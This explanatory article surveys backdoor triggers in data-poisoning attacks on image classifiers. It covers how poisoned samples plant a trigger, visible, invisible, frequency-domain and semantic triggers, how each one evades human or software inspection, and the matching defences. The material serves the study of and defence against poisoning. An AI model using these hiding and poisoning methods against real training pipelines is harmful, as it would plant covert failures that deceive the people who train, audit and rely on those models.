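# Types of backdoor trigger in data-poisoning attacks: visibility, meaning, design, physical form and variation between samples

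## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A data-poisoning backdoor attack plants altered examples in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The resulting model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain pattern or feature, called the trigger. The attack is possible because people who train models often download datasets or buy them from suppliers, and these datasets are too large to check by hand. Research on backdoors in deep learning dates from 2017, and most of it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers, which range from a square of white pixels to a pair of sunglasses or a word in a sentence.

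### What 500 bad examples do to a classifier

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts photographs into ten classes, including dogs, ships and trucks. It collects 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of each class, each with a label that names its class. The program is a neural network, a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

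The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. During training, the computer runs a photograph through the network, compares the scores with the label, and calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is large when the labelled class gets a low score. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this process many times for all 50,000 photographs. In symbols, the goal of training is to find the weights Θ that minimise Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ), where xᵢ is a photograph, zᵢ its label, F_Θ the network and L the loss.

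Because the loss does not include a definition of a truck, any regularity in the pixels that helps predict the label lowers it. That regularity can be in the wheels or in the asphalt underneath them.

Now an attacker gets hold of 500 of the photographs, which is 1% of the set. The attacker picks them from the nine classes other than trucks, paints a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes each label to "truck". Training then goes ahead as before. In an altered photograph of a dog, the fur and ears still count heavily towards "dog", because the network has also trained on more than 4,900 untouched dog photographs. The label is now "truck", so the loss on this picture is large. The network could reduce the loss by memorising each of the 500 pictures separately, but it is simpler to learn to link the square with "truck", since all 500 have the square and (if the corner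 is otherwise unremarkable) no other photograph does. This makes the square a more reliable predictor of the label "truck" than wheels are.

A toy calculation shows why the shortcut has little effect on the loss for clean examples. Suppose the altered dog scores 9 for "dog" and 2 for "truck" from its ordinary features. If part of the network detects the square and adds 10 to the truck score, "truck" wins by 12 to 9 and the loss falls. On a photograph without the square, the detector outputs zero, so training on the 49,500 clean examples does little to remove the link. Real networks spread this computation over many weights, but training favors the shortcut for the same reason.

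### Counting how well the attack worked

The company tests its network on 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 per class. If the network labels 9,300 correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. If the same network trained on the untouched data had labeled 9,320 correctly, the gap of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to raise suspicion.

The attacker cares about a second figure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered non-truck photographs that the network labels "truck". If the square is stamped on the 9,000 test photographs that do not show trucks, and the network labels 8,820 of them "truck", the ASR is 8,820 / 9,000, or 98%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR as the probability that a triggered test input receives the target label, and its formula draws inputs from the whole test set. Including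 the 1,000 real trucks can mislead, because a network with no backdoor would then have an ASR of nearly 10% simply from recognising trucks. The third standard figure is the poisoning rate, the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set, which here is 500 / 50,000, or 1%.

An attacker wants a high ASR and undamaged clean accuracy at the lowest possible poisoning rate. Undamaged clean accuracy distinguishes a backdoor from cruder sabotage. An earlier attack on collaborative training poisoned 10% of the data and made a model get one class wrong 99% of the time, but testing the model on a validation set (held-back examples with known labels) would have revealed the damage. The same test would not reveal a backdoor, because the held-back examples do not carry the trigger.

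### BadNets on handwritten digits

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) credits the first backdoor attack in deep learning to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The three New York University researchers began with a thought experiment in which an attacker builds a backdoor from separate networks. One network classifies the image, another detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the classification when the trigger is present. But the customer usually specifies the network's architecture and would notice the extra parts. The researchers wanted to know whether a single ordinary network could do both jobs if only its weights were changed.

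They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using a small network that reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was always dark in the clean images. They then added copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set, each with a trigger and a false label, and retrained the network.

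With the single pixel, they ran all 90 attacks in which digit *i* with the trigger should be classified as digit *j*. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some runs it was slightly below. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, so the ASR was at least 99.91% in every run. In a harder version, they trained the network to add one to each triggered digit, so it still had to recognize the digit before giving the wrong answer. Average error in that version was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% for the honest network.

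Gu and colleagues also examined the filters in the network's first layer, which are small pattern detectors that slide across the image, and found that some had become dedicated to the trigger. This is fairly direct evidence for the shortcut described above. In a later experiment on street signs, they found no such filters in the first layer, perhaps because the signs and their triggers appeared at many sizes and angles. They did find groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the filter layers) that were active only when the trigger was present.

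Digits on a black background are close to the easiest possible case. The paper reports that the attack worked with triggered images at "only 10%" of the training set, which is heavy poisoning compared with the running example. More poison raised the ASR further but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. In some runs the researchers also had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before the training error would settle. Someone who only supplies data could not make those adjustments.

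### What the attacker controls

*BadNets* assumes a malicious trainer to whom the customer has outsourced all of the training. Much later work assumes a weaker attacker, who can change only the training data in what is called a poison-only attack. In a training-controlled attack, as in *BadNets*, the attacker also decides how the training runs, and can therefore adjust the trigger and the weights to fit each other. Li and colleagues link these two levels of control to three everyday situations.

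| What the victim takes from an outsider | What the attacker can change | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | Everything, including the data |
| A training service | The training data and the training procedure | The finished model and the handling of inputs |
| A finished model | The data, the procedure and the model itself | The handling of inputs, and the model if the victim has its files |

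With each row down the table, the attacker has more power and the defender has less. An attack that needs only the dataset therefore also works in the other two rows. The *BadNets* recipe changes only images and labels, so Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) could classify it as data poisoning in *BackdoorBench*, a test suite of 20 attacks and 32 defences, despite its original setting. Some authors separate out attacks that edit a network's weights directly and may involve no poisoned data at all. *IBD-PSC* (2024), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, calls these "model-controlled".

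*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a poison-only attack. The attacker is a dishonest data supplier who can alter a fraction of the samples but does not control training or know what kind of network the victim will use. A 99% success rate achieved by an attacker who ran the training is weak evidence of what a data supplier could achieve with the same trigger.

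### The attack as four functions

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reduce every poison-only attack to one formula:

x_ε = g₃(g₁(ε), g₂(D₀)),  y_ε = g₄(y₀)

D₀ is the clean dataset, ε is the raw material of the trigger, y₀ is a sample's original label, and x_ε and y_ε are the poisoned input and its label. The attacker makes a trigger, chooses some clean samples, combines them with the trigger, and decides their labels.

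The function g₁ generates the trigger, which in the running example is a white square. The function g₂ selects the samples to poison, here 500 random photographs from the nine other classes. Random choice is the most common method, but some attackers rank the candidates, for instance by how often a network learns and then forgets each poisoned sample during training, and keep the ones that contribute most. The function g₃ combines the trigger with the sample. For the square, it overwrites a few corner pixels, but it could instead blend a faint image over the whole photograph or bend the photograph slightly. The function g₄ assigns the label, and in the example it returns "truck" whatever the original label was. In the attack where *BadNets* raised each digit by one, g₄(y₀) is the next digit.

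The choice of g₄ also determines whether poisoning is dirty-label or clean-label. The running example is dirty-label because the attacker relabels the poisoned samples as the target class. Corallo and colleagues call this the most widely adopted setting for testing backdoors. Its weakness is that a dog labelled "truck" looks like a mistake to anyone who opens the files, even if the trigger is invisible.

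In clean-label poisoning, g₄ leaves the labels unchanged and g₂ selects samples only from the target class. The attacker would add the square to 500 of the 5,000 truck photographs and keep their truck labels, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels would find nothing wrong. The trigger is harder for the network to learn, however, because a truck with a square in the corner still has its wheels and cab. The network can predict the label from those, so reducing the loss does little to make it use the square. Clean-label attackers therefore have to do extra work. According to Li and colleagues, the first of them altered the target-class images beforehand to make their natural features less useful and the trigger more useful. The size of the target class also limits the poisoning rate. With 5,000 trucks in a set of 50,000, an attacker who can only alter existing samples cannot exceed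 a rate of 10%, and at 1% has already altered a tenth of the class.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, which people often confuse with backdoors, are inputs changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. A photograph altered this way may look much like one carrying a backdoor trigger, but it exploits errors that an honestly trained network makes anyway. The attacker therefore needs no access to the training and acts only once the model is in use. A backdoor attacker has to interfere with the training, but can then choose almost any trigger, because the training gives the trigger its effect.

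Running a suspicious input through a second network trained on clean data usually distinguishes a backdoor trigger from an adversarial example. The second network will still classify the image with the white square as a dog, but there is a fair chance that it will misclassify an adversarial example. The distinction is less clear when some attackers compute an adversarial pattern and then use it as their trigger. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are designed to detect particular properties of an input and respond to them.

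### Five ways to describe a trigger, three places to look for it

Researchers classify triggers by five properties. A trigger is visible if a person looking at the poisoned sample would notice the change, and invisible otherwise. It is semantic if people recognise it as a meaningful object, attribute or expression, such as a racing stripe on a car, and non-semantic if it is only a pattern. An attacker may design a trigger by hand or learn it by optimising an objective on data or a model. An attacker adds a digital trigger by editing the file, while a physical trigger is in the scene before the camera records it. A static trigger has the same pattern and position in every sample, while a dynamic one varies between samples. The white square is visible, non-semantic, manually designed, digital and static. Other triggers are harder to classify, and published classifications of them sometimes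 differ.

Wu and colleagues treat the first four axes as properties of g₁, which makes the trigger, and the last as a property of g₃, which fuses the trigger with the sample.

A defender can look for the backdoor in the training data, the trained model or the incoming input. In the running example, the training data contain 500 photographs that share a square and a suspicious label. The trained model contains weights that link the square to "truck". The input is a photograph of a dog that the network classifies as a truck until someone covers its corner. Of the 32 defences in *BackdoorBench*, 18 run after training, eight before or during it, and six when an input arrives. A company that bought its dataset can search all three, but a customer who uses someone else's model over the internet sees only the inputs and the answers.

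## Visible and invisible triggers

After the attack on the ten-class photograph set, the truck folder holds 5,500 pictures, and one in eleven has a white square in the bottom right corner. A person scrolling through the folder would probably notice, and deleting every picture with a square would end the attack. The square could also alert whoever monitors the model's inputs. According to Li and colleagues, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to discuss how to avoid such detection. Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that people would overlook even while examining the poisoned samples, so that nobody would remove the samples or discover the trigger and use the backdoor themselves.

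In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish visible from invisible triggers with a function D(x′), which equals 1 if a person or a machine can detect that the sample x′ is malicious, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can calculate D for a human observer, so many attackers instead limit the size of the change by requiring ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the clean picture, the bars stand for some measure of distance, and ε is a small number. People may still notice a change that is small by this measure.

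### Four ways to hide a trigger

In blending, the attacker mixes a faint second picture into the whole photograph:

x′ = (1 − a)x + at

Here t is the trigger picture and a is its weight, between 0 and 1. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If a pixel of brightness 100 is blended with a trigger pixel of brightness 200 at a weight of 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120.

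Chen and colleagues tried this on a face-recognition network, using about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. The triggers were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. Adding 115 photographs with the cartoon at a weight of 0.02 gave an ASR of 83% when the attacker raised the weight to 0.2 to use the backdoor, but only 37% at a weight of 0.1. The noise had to be stronger, and reached an ASR of 97% with a weight of 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use. Accuracy on clean faces hardly changed. At a weight of 0.2, the researchers could clearly see Hello Kitty as a watermark but still found the noise hard to notice, though they were judging pictures they had made themselves. This method hides the poisoned samples better than the triggered inputs, where the trigger's weight is 2.5 to 10 times as high.

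A second method hides the trigger in the last binary digit of an image's brightness values. Each value is stored as eight binary digits, and changing the last one changes the value by only 1, for example from 142 (10001110) to 143 (10001111). People cannot see the difference between these two shades, so an attacker can replace the last digits of successive values with the bits of a secret text. This is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files.

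In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid a repeated word in the lowest binary digits of pictures' brightness values. They poisoned 5% of the training data from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. Training took 300 passes through the data to settle with a text of 200 characters, but 11 with 600 characters. The longer text is easier to learn partly because it is less well hidden. Each picture has 3,072 brightness values, three for each pixel, so the lowest digits hold 384 characters. The rest spills over into the second-lowest digits, which are each worth 2. As in *BadNets*, the attacker also controls the training.

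Attackers can also borrow a method from adversarial examples and compute a faint, noise-like pattern that a network responds to strongly, while keeping the pattern's size under a limit. Li, Xue and colleagues also did this. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to compute different noise for every picture.

The fourth method warps the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a four-by-four grid of points over the picture, draws a random displacement for each point, and scales the displacements to a chosen strength. It interpolates smoothly between the points to give every pixel its own small displacement, and trims any that would reach past the edge. Each pixel of the poisoned picture then takes its colour from the displaced position in the original. The displacements are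 the same for every picture, so the trigger is one particular warp.

At first the networks learned small pixel-level artefacts that came with that warp instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy to find by trigger inversion (a search for a small change that sends many inputs to one class). Nguyen and Tran, whose attacker controls the training, therefore applied the exact warp to 10% of the training pictures and changed their labels to the target class. They gave another 20% a randomly disturbed warp and kept the correct labels. The artefacts no longer predicted the target class, so the network had to learn the exact warp. The ASR on four datasets was between 98.8% and 99.9%. Li and colleagues also class an attack that uses style transfer, which gives one picture the colours and textures of another, as invisible.

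### Reflections

A trigger can also be easy to see without arousing suspicion. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used reflections like those in photographs taken through a window. Their attack, Refool, creates a poisoned image x′ = x + r ⊗ k, where x is the original image, r is the picture to be reflected, and k is a filter that imitates the effects of the glass and the camera. If the scene and the reflection are both in focus, k only dims the reflection. If the reflection is out of focus, k blurs it, and if the glass is thick, k produces two shifted copies.

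To test Refool, Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class and kept the correct labels. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, this was 3.16% of the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) was 91.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 86.3%. The lowest ASR across the five datasets in their main tests was 75.2%. Refool's trigger is more accurately described as visible but plausible, because viewers can see the reflections and the attacker relies on viewers taking them for ordinary ones. The survey by Li and colleagues, however, discusses Refool under invisible attacks.

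### How big is the change?

Researchers who call a trigger invisible often support the claim with a measure of similarity between the clean and poisoned pictures. The simplest is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) takes in the whole picture. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average over all pixels of the squared change in brightness:

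PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher figure means that the two pictures are closer.

In a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels (1,024 in all), a 3 × 3 patch that changes each of its nine pixels by 128 has an MSE of 9 × 128² / 1,024 = 144 and a PSNR of about 26.5 dB. A faint blend that changes every pixel by 20 has an MSE of 20² = 400 and a PSNR of about 22.1 dB. If the attacker changes only the lowest bit, no pixel changes by more than 1, so the MSE is at most 1 and the PSNR is at least 48.1 dB.

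| Change | L-infinity distance | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch, nine pixels by 128 | 128 | 144 | 26.5 dB |
| Blend, every pixel by 20 | 20 | 400 | 22.1 dB |
| Lowest bit only | 1 | at most 1 | at least 48.1 dB |

By PSNR, the obvious patch is a smaller change than the faint blend. By L-infinity distance it is more than six times as large. (The floor of 48.1 dB also depends on the attacker stopping at the lowest bit. With the two lowest bits in use throughout, a pixel can change by 3 and the floor drops to 38.6 dB.)

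The structural similarity index (SSIM) is supposed to be closer to human vision, which is especially sensitive to changes in structure. It divides both pictures into blocks and compares each block x with its counterpart y in brightness, contrast and structure. With equal weights, the score for a block is

[(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] × [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

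where μ is a block's mean brightness, σ its standard deviation, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two blocks, and the C's are small constants that prevent division by zero. The SSIM of the whole picture is the average over its blocks, and identical pictures score 1.

This measure does not always separate the two triggers either. If the same picture is divided into 64 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and the patch lies inside one of them, the average score is 63/64, or 0.984, even if that block scores 0. If every block has a mean brightness of 100 and the other trigger brightens the whole picture by 20, contrast and structure stay the same and the brightness term is about 0.984, so the two triggers tie. A blend with its own texture would score lower.

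Liu and colleagues measured their reflections in the same way. A mixture of the three kinds of reflection had an average PSNR of 25.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.828, while the double reflections scored only 23.0 dB and 0.786. These scores are poor for a trigger meant to pass inspection, but they measure how much an image differs from the original, not how odd it looks.

### Asking people to find the trigger

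A more direct test of visibility is to show the pictures to people. Nguyen and Tran took 25 traffic signs from GTSRB, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They taught 40 participants how the attack works and what its traces look like, then asked them whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. They did this for five kinds of trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each.

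| Trigger | Triggered pictures that participants spotted | Clean pictures that participants wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% |
| Blended picture | 98.6% | 10.1% |
| Faint stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% |
| Reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% |
| Warp | 61.4% | 17.4% |

The warp was by far the hardest trigger to find, but Nguyen and Tran's own figures show that participants suspected warped pictures more than three times as often as clean ones. That result does not support their description of the warp as "imperceptible by even sharp-eyed people". Two of the warped pictures that participants suspected most often showed a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

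The blended trigger did worse than the patch, as it did on PSNR in the worked example, though a fainter blend would presumably have done better. Participants who knew about the reflections found nearly all of them, so plausibility may protect a trigger only from people who are not looking for it.

Later attacks have done better in such tests. In a test of *Megatron* (2024), a clean-label attack on vision transformers, a type of image network, volunteers saw each clean picture beside its poisoned copy and had to choose the poisoned one. For about half of the poisoned pictures, fewer than 48% of the answers were right, which is no better than guessing, but some of the other pictures may have been easy. In a separate test, volunteers rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and more than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9.

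*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested whether people could pick out the one poisoned picture in a group of five. The tests used 200 groups from each dataset and 20 participants, who had been told what triggers typically look like. Their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the 80% expected from guessing.

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes a test of a visible trigger, a harness inserted into pictures as an object that belongs there. The 40 participants looked at ten pictures with an inserted harness and ten that had contained one from the start, and had to say which were poisoned. They were wrong 51.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. This shows that a trigger can be visible without helping people tell which pictures are poisoned. The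 same test for rival attacks used ordinary clean pictures for comparison, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### What an inspector has to work with

Most of these tests are easier than real inspection, because someone inspecting a dataset never sees the clean original beside the poisoned copy. The volunteers for *Megatron* did, and Nguyen and Tran's participants had both versions of every sign somewhere among their 50 pictures. A trigger that people miss even with the original in front of them, as they often did with *Megatron*, is therefore well hidden. But the 61% success rate on the warped signs may overstate how well an inspector without the originals would do. PSNR and SSIM have the same limitation, since both compare the poisoned picture with an original that the inspector does not have.

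Real inspection is also harder because poisoned pictures are rarer. They made up half of Nguyen and Tran's test but are only 1% of the running example. An inspector who checks 200 photographs at random from that set will see two poisoned ones on average. At the rates for the warp, the inspector would catch about one of them and wrongly suspect about 34 of the 198 clean photographs. However, an inspector can also look through everything under one label and notice what recurs, which a test with isolated pictures does not allow, and this works well for a white square but badly for a warp.

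An inspector can also check the labels, and Li and colleagues note that most invisible attacks are dirty-label, meaning that the poisoned samples are mislabelled. These wrong labels can be conspicuous. In an experiment with faces, Chen and colleagues added 115 randomly chosen faces to the training set, presumably nearly all of other people, and labelled them all with the target person's name. The set averaged about 470 photographs per person, so roughly a fifth of the photographs under the target's name would show someone else. An attacker who wants to avoid detection by a human inspector therefore needs clean labels as well as a hidden trigger.

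### Invisible to people, detectable by software

An invisible trigger works only if the victim's network can detect it, so in principle another program can detect it too. Li, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a trigger in the lowest bits of the data disturbs those bits' natural distribution, and that neural networks are good at detecting this disturbance.

Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, looked for a trace common to many triggers. They used the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool that JPEG compression also relies on, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. For a picture g of N × N pixels, the strength of the pattern with frequencies u and v is

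D(u, v) = w(u) w(v) Σₓ Σᵧ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)u / N] cos[π(y + ½)v / N]

where w is a scaling factor. Low frequencies describe brightness that changes slowly across the picture, such as a sky. High frequencies describe abrupt changes from one pixel to the next.

They averaged the spectra of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and of 1,000 photographs of faces. Most of the strength was in the low frequencies and fell steadily towards the high ones, as earlier research had found for natural images. They then added eight kinds of trigger from earlier attacks, visible and invisible, and every one left strong high-frequency traces. A small patch has sharp edges, which take many high-frequency waves to describe. Blending overlays two unrelated pictures, so neighbouring pixels resemble each other less. Some invisible triggers are themselves high-frequency noise.

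Zeng and colleagues then built a detector that needs no knowledge of the attacker's trigger. They distorted copies of clean pictures in five generic ways, adding white rectangles, coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows or a faint second picture. They converted the clean and distorted pictures into frequencies and trained a network to tell them apart. They then tested it on pictures with real triggers, none of which had been used in training. On average it detected 98.5% of the triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10 it detected 90.5% of the pictures with white squares and 99.99% of those with triggers from one of the invisible attacks. A detector trained on ordinary pixels instead of frequencies detected 1.4% and 56.5%.

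Half of the pictures in each of these tests were poisoned, which makes the detector look better than it would where poisoned pictures are rarer. Its accuracy and detection rate on CIFAR-10 imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean pictures. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 450 of the 500 poisoned photographs in the running example, along with about 1,140 clean ones. A defender cleaning a training set could discard all of these without much harm, though about 50 poisoned photographs would remain. False alarms are a more serious problem if the detector screens inputs to a working system. On traffic signs, the implied false alarm rate is about 12%.

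The detector also did much worse on kinds of picture it had not been trained on. After training on CIFAR-10, it still caught 99.6% of the white squares on traffic signs, but it must also have flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean and 100 distorted traffic-sign pictures removed most of the false alarms but cut the detection of blended triggers from 96% to 46%.

### Smoother triggers

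Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger without the high frequencies. Using a trained network, they repeatedly computed a change that made the network more likely to assign pictures to one class, and passed it through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies much as blurring does. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger had an ASR of 97.3% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. Triggers made by blurring arbitrary patches and photographs had an average ASR of 75.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 76.3%.

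Further training on one blurred pattern taught the detector to recognise only that pattern. Training it on the optimised smooth trigger worked better. It then classified 82% of pictures correctly in a test with that trigger, and detected an average of 89% of pictures with other blurred patterns it had not seen. Filtering incoming pictures with this detector reduced the smooth trigger's ASR to 19.7%. However, the defender in this experiment already had the attacker's trigger to train on.

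Other attackers build the trigger directly in the spectrum. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), this is appealing because a change to one frequency spreads thinly over the whole picture, and people have difficulty seeing it as long as it stays below a threshold. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes earlier smooth triggers as still visible. Its own attack alters only certain frequencies, chosen for the model's sensitivity to them. The paper also proposes two defences, which both alter the spectrum of the incoming picture to weaken such triggers.

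*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) aims for a trigger that is hidden in both the picture and its spectrum, since a carelessly chosen frequency trigger leaves obvious marks in the spectrum. The attack therefore penalises the distance between the clean and poisoned spectra. The paper notes that this distance is the same whether measured in frequencies or in pixels. PSNR depends only on this distance, so it does not reflect where in the spectrum a change lies. A smooth trigger and a noisy one can have identical PSNR scores, although a detector like the one Zeng and colleagues first built would find the noisy one far more easily.

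*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines limits on the training trigger's frequencies with limits on its visibility and strength. Once the model is in use, the attacker switches to a family of different triggers that never appeared in the training data but produce similar activity inside the network. Finding and filtering out the training trigger therefore does not block the others. Feng and colleagues report high attack success across several datasets and types of network. They consider defences that reshape the network's internal representations especially relevant, because the triggers produce similar representations even if they look different.

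## Semantic and non-semantic triggers

A frequency detector like the one Zeng and colleagues built detects marks that an added trigger leaves in a picture. An attacker can avoid leaving these marks by using an object already in the picture as the trigger. For example, if some of the dog photographs in the ten-class set show a flower, the attacker can relabel them as "truck" without changing any pixels. The flower is then a semantic trigger because it is a meaningful object, unlike the white square.

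### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about whether a semantic trigger must be a feature that the sample already contains. On the narrow definition it must, so an attacker only has to change the label. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) define semantic backdoors as ones that work on "unmodified digital inputs". Li and colleagues credit them with the idea in their survey, and illustrate it with a photograph of a bird and a person that is unchanged except for its label, "car". *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) still uses this definition, and contrasts natural features such as green cars with patterns that an attacker adds.

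Under the broad definition, a trigger is semantic if it has a recognisable meaning, even if the attacker added it with editing software. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses the word for sunglasses that an image-editing model adds to people's faces. Other researchers inserted a harness into pictures to test whether people would notice it, and that harness is also semantic in this sense.

A flower in a photograph of a dog shows where the two definitions part.

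| How the trigger gets into the picture | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| The flower was growing beside the dog | Semantic | Semantic |
| The attacker put a real flower beside the dog, then took the photograph | Semantic | Semantic |
| The attacker pasted a flower into the file | Non-semantic | Semantic |
| The attacker pasted a white square into the file | Non-semantic | Non-semantic |

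The second row counts as semantic under the narrow definition because Bagdasaryan and colleagues allow features that appear only if the attacker introduces them, such as a special hat, as long as nobody edits the file.

A few papers use "semantic" even more loosely. *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature* (2024) derives its trigger from "semantic features", meaning a network's internal activity. People cannot see this trigger, so it is non-semantic on both definitions.

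Under the narrow definition, the attacker does not edit the pictures. An attacker who also leaves the labels unchanged can only choose which genuine examples go into the dataset. These attacks are therefore nearly always dirty-label, so checking the labels can reveal them.

### Cars with racing stripes

Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their private data and a central server averages the resulting changes. Because participants never share their data, no one else can check it for false labels.

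The researchers divided the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom took part in each round. They chose three features that some of the pictures already had: green paint (30 cars), racing stripes (21 cars) and a vertically striped wall behind the car (12 cars). The attacker wanted the shared model to classify cars with the chosen feature as birds. For each feature, the researchers held back three pictures for testing and gave the rest only to the attacker.

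The 18 striped cars used for training are 0.036% of the whole training set, but the attack required more than this small share of poisoned data. The attacker poisoned 20 of every 64 pictures in its own training, then multiplied the resulting changes to the model by 100 to cancel out the averaging with other participants' changes. After a single contribution of this kind, the ASR immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Without the multiplication, poisoned data failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. When the attackers could contribute repeatedly, they needed 20% of the participants to achieve with data alone what 1% achieved with the multiplication.

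The test was also narrow. The researchers calculated the ASR from 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of the three pictures they had held back, so the result shows that the model misclassified three particular cars but is weaker evidence about racing stripes in general.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider semantic backdoors more powerful than pixel patterns because the attacker need not modify the input when the model is in use. They give the example of an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to do this with adversarial examples, whereas a backdoor causes the mistake in every car that runs the model, wherever the advertisement already hangs.

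### Two ordinary objects together

A trigger can also be a combination of features that are harmless separately. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to give a wrong answer only when two familiar features appear together. On CIFAR-10, for example, a program called a mixer combines pictures of an aeroplane and a car, and the attacker labels the result "bird". A picture of either one alone keeps its correct class.

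The toy scores from the white-square example show how this can work. Suppose an aeroplane scores 9 for "aeroplane", a car scores 9 for "car", and the trained network adds 6 to the "bird" score for each of them. The network still labels a picture of an aeroplane alone as "aeroplane", by 9 to 6. If the picture contains both, the network labels it "bird", because that score reaches 12 while the other two stay at 9.

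Lin and colleagues tried the attack on seven tasks. The backdoored networks were about as accurate on ordinary data as clean versions, and neither of the two backdoor scanners tested found any of the backdoors. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) later reran the aeroplane-and-car attack with Lin and colleagues' code, and its detector correctly identified "bird" as the only compromised class.

Li and colleagues class the composite attack as semantic, and say that in semantic attacks the poisoned picture is identical to the clean one. This is true when an attacker photographs two real objects side by side once the model is in use. But the mixer creates the poisoned training pictures, so the attack doesn't fit the narrow definition of semantic during training.

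### Smiles and photo filters

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) looked for triggers that would work at an automated passport gate, where travellers have to take off hats and glasses but may still move their faces. They ran one experiment with edited photographs and another with natural expressions.

The edited photographs were made with four filters from FaceApp, a popular phone app that makes a face look older, younger, made-up or smiling. The network had to recognise ten celebrities from 250 to 550 photographs of each. The attacker applied a filter to photographs of one celebrity and labelled them as another. The filters changed 78% to 88% of the picture, far more than a small patch does, but the results look like the pictures people ordinarily post online.

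The natural expressions came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by person and expression. With these photographs, the backdoored model was meant to recognise anyone making the trigger expression as the target person.

| Trigger | ASR at the lower poisoning rate | ASR at the higher poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70.0% (at 10%) | 85.0% (at 15%) |
| Young-age filter | 66.7% (at 10%) | 94.7% (at 15%) |
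| Make-up filter | 58.3% (at 10%) | 68.4% (at 15%) |
| Smile filter | 81.8% (at 10%) | 89.5% (at 15%) |
| Natural smile | 70% (at 33%) | 90% (at 50%) |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% (at 33%) | 70% (at 50%) |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% (at 33%) | 60% (at 50%) |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% (at 33%) | 80% (at 50%) |

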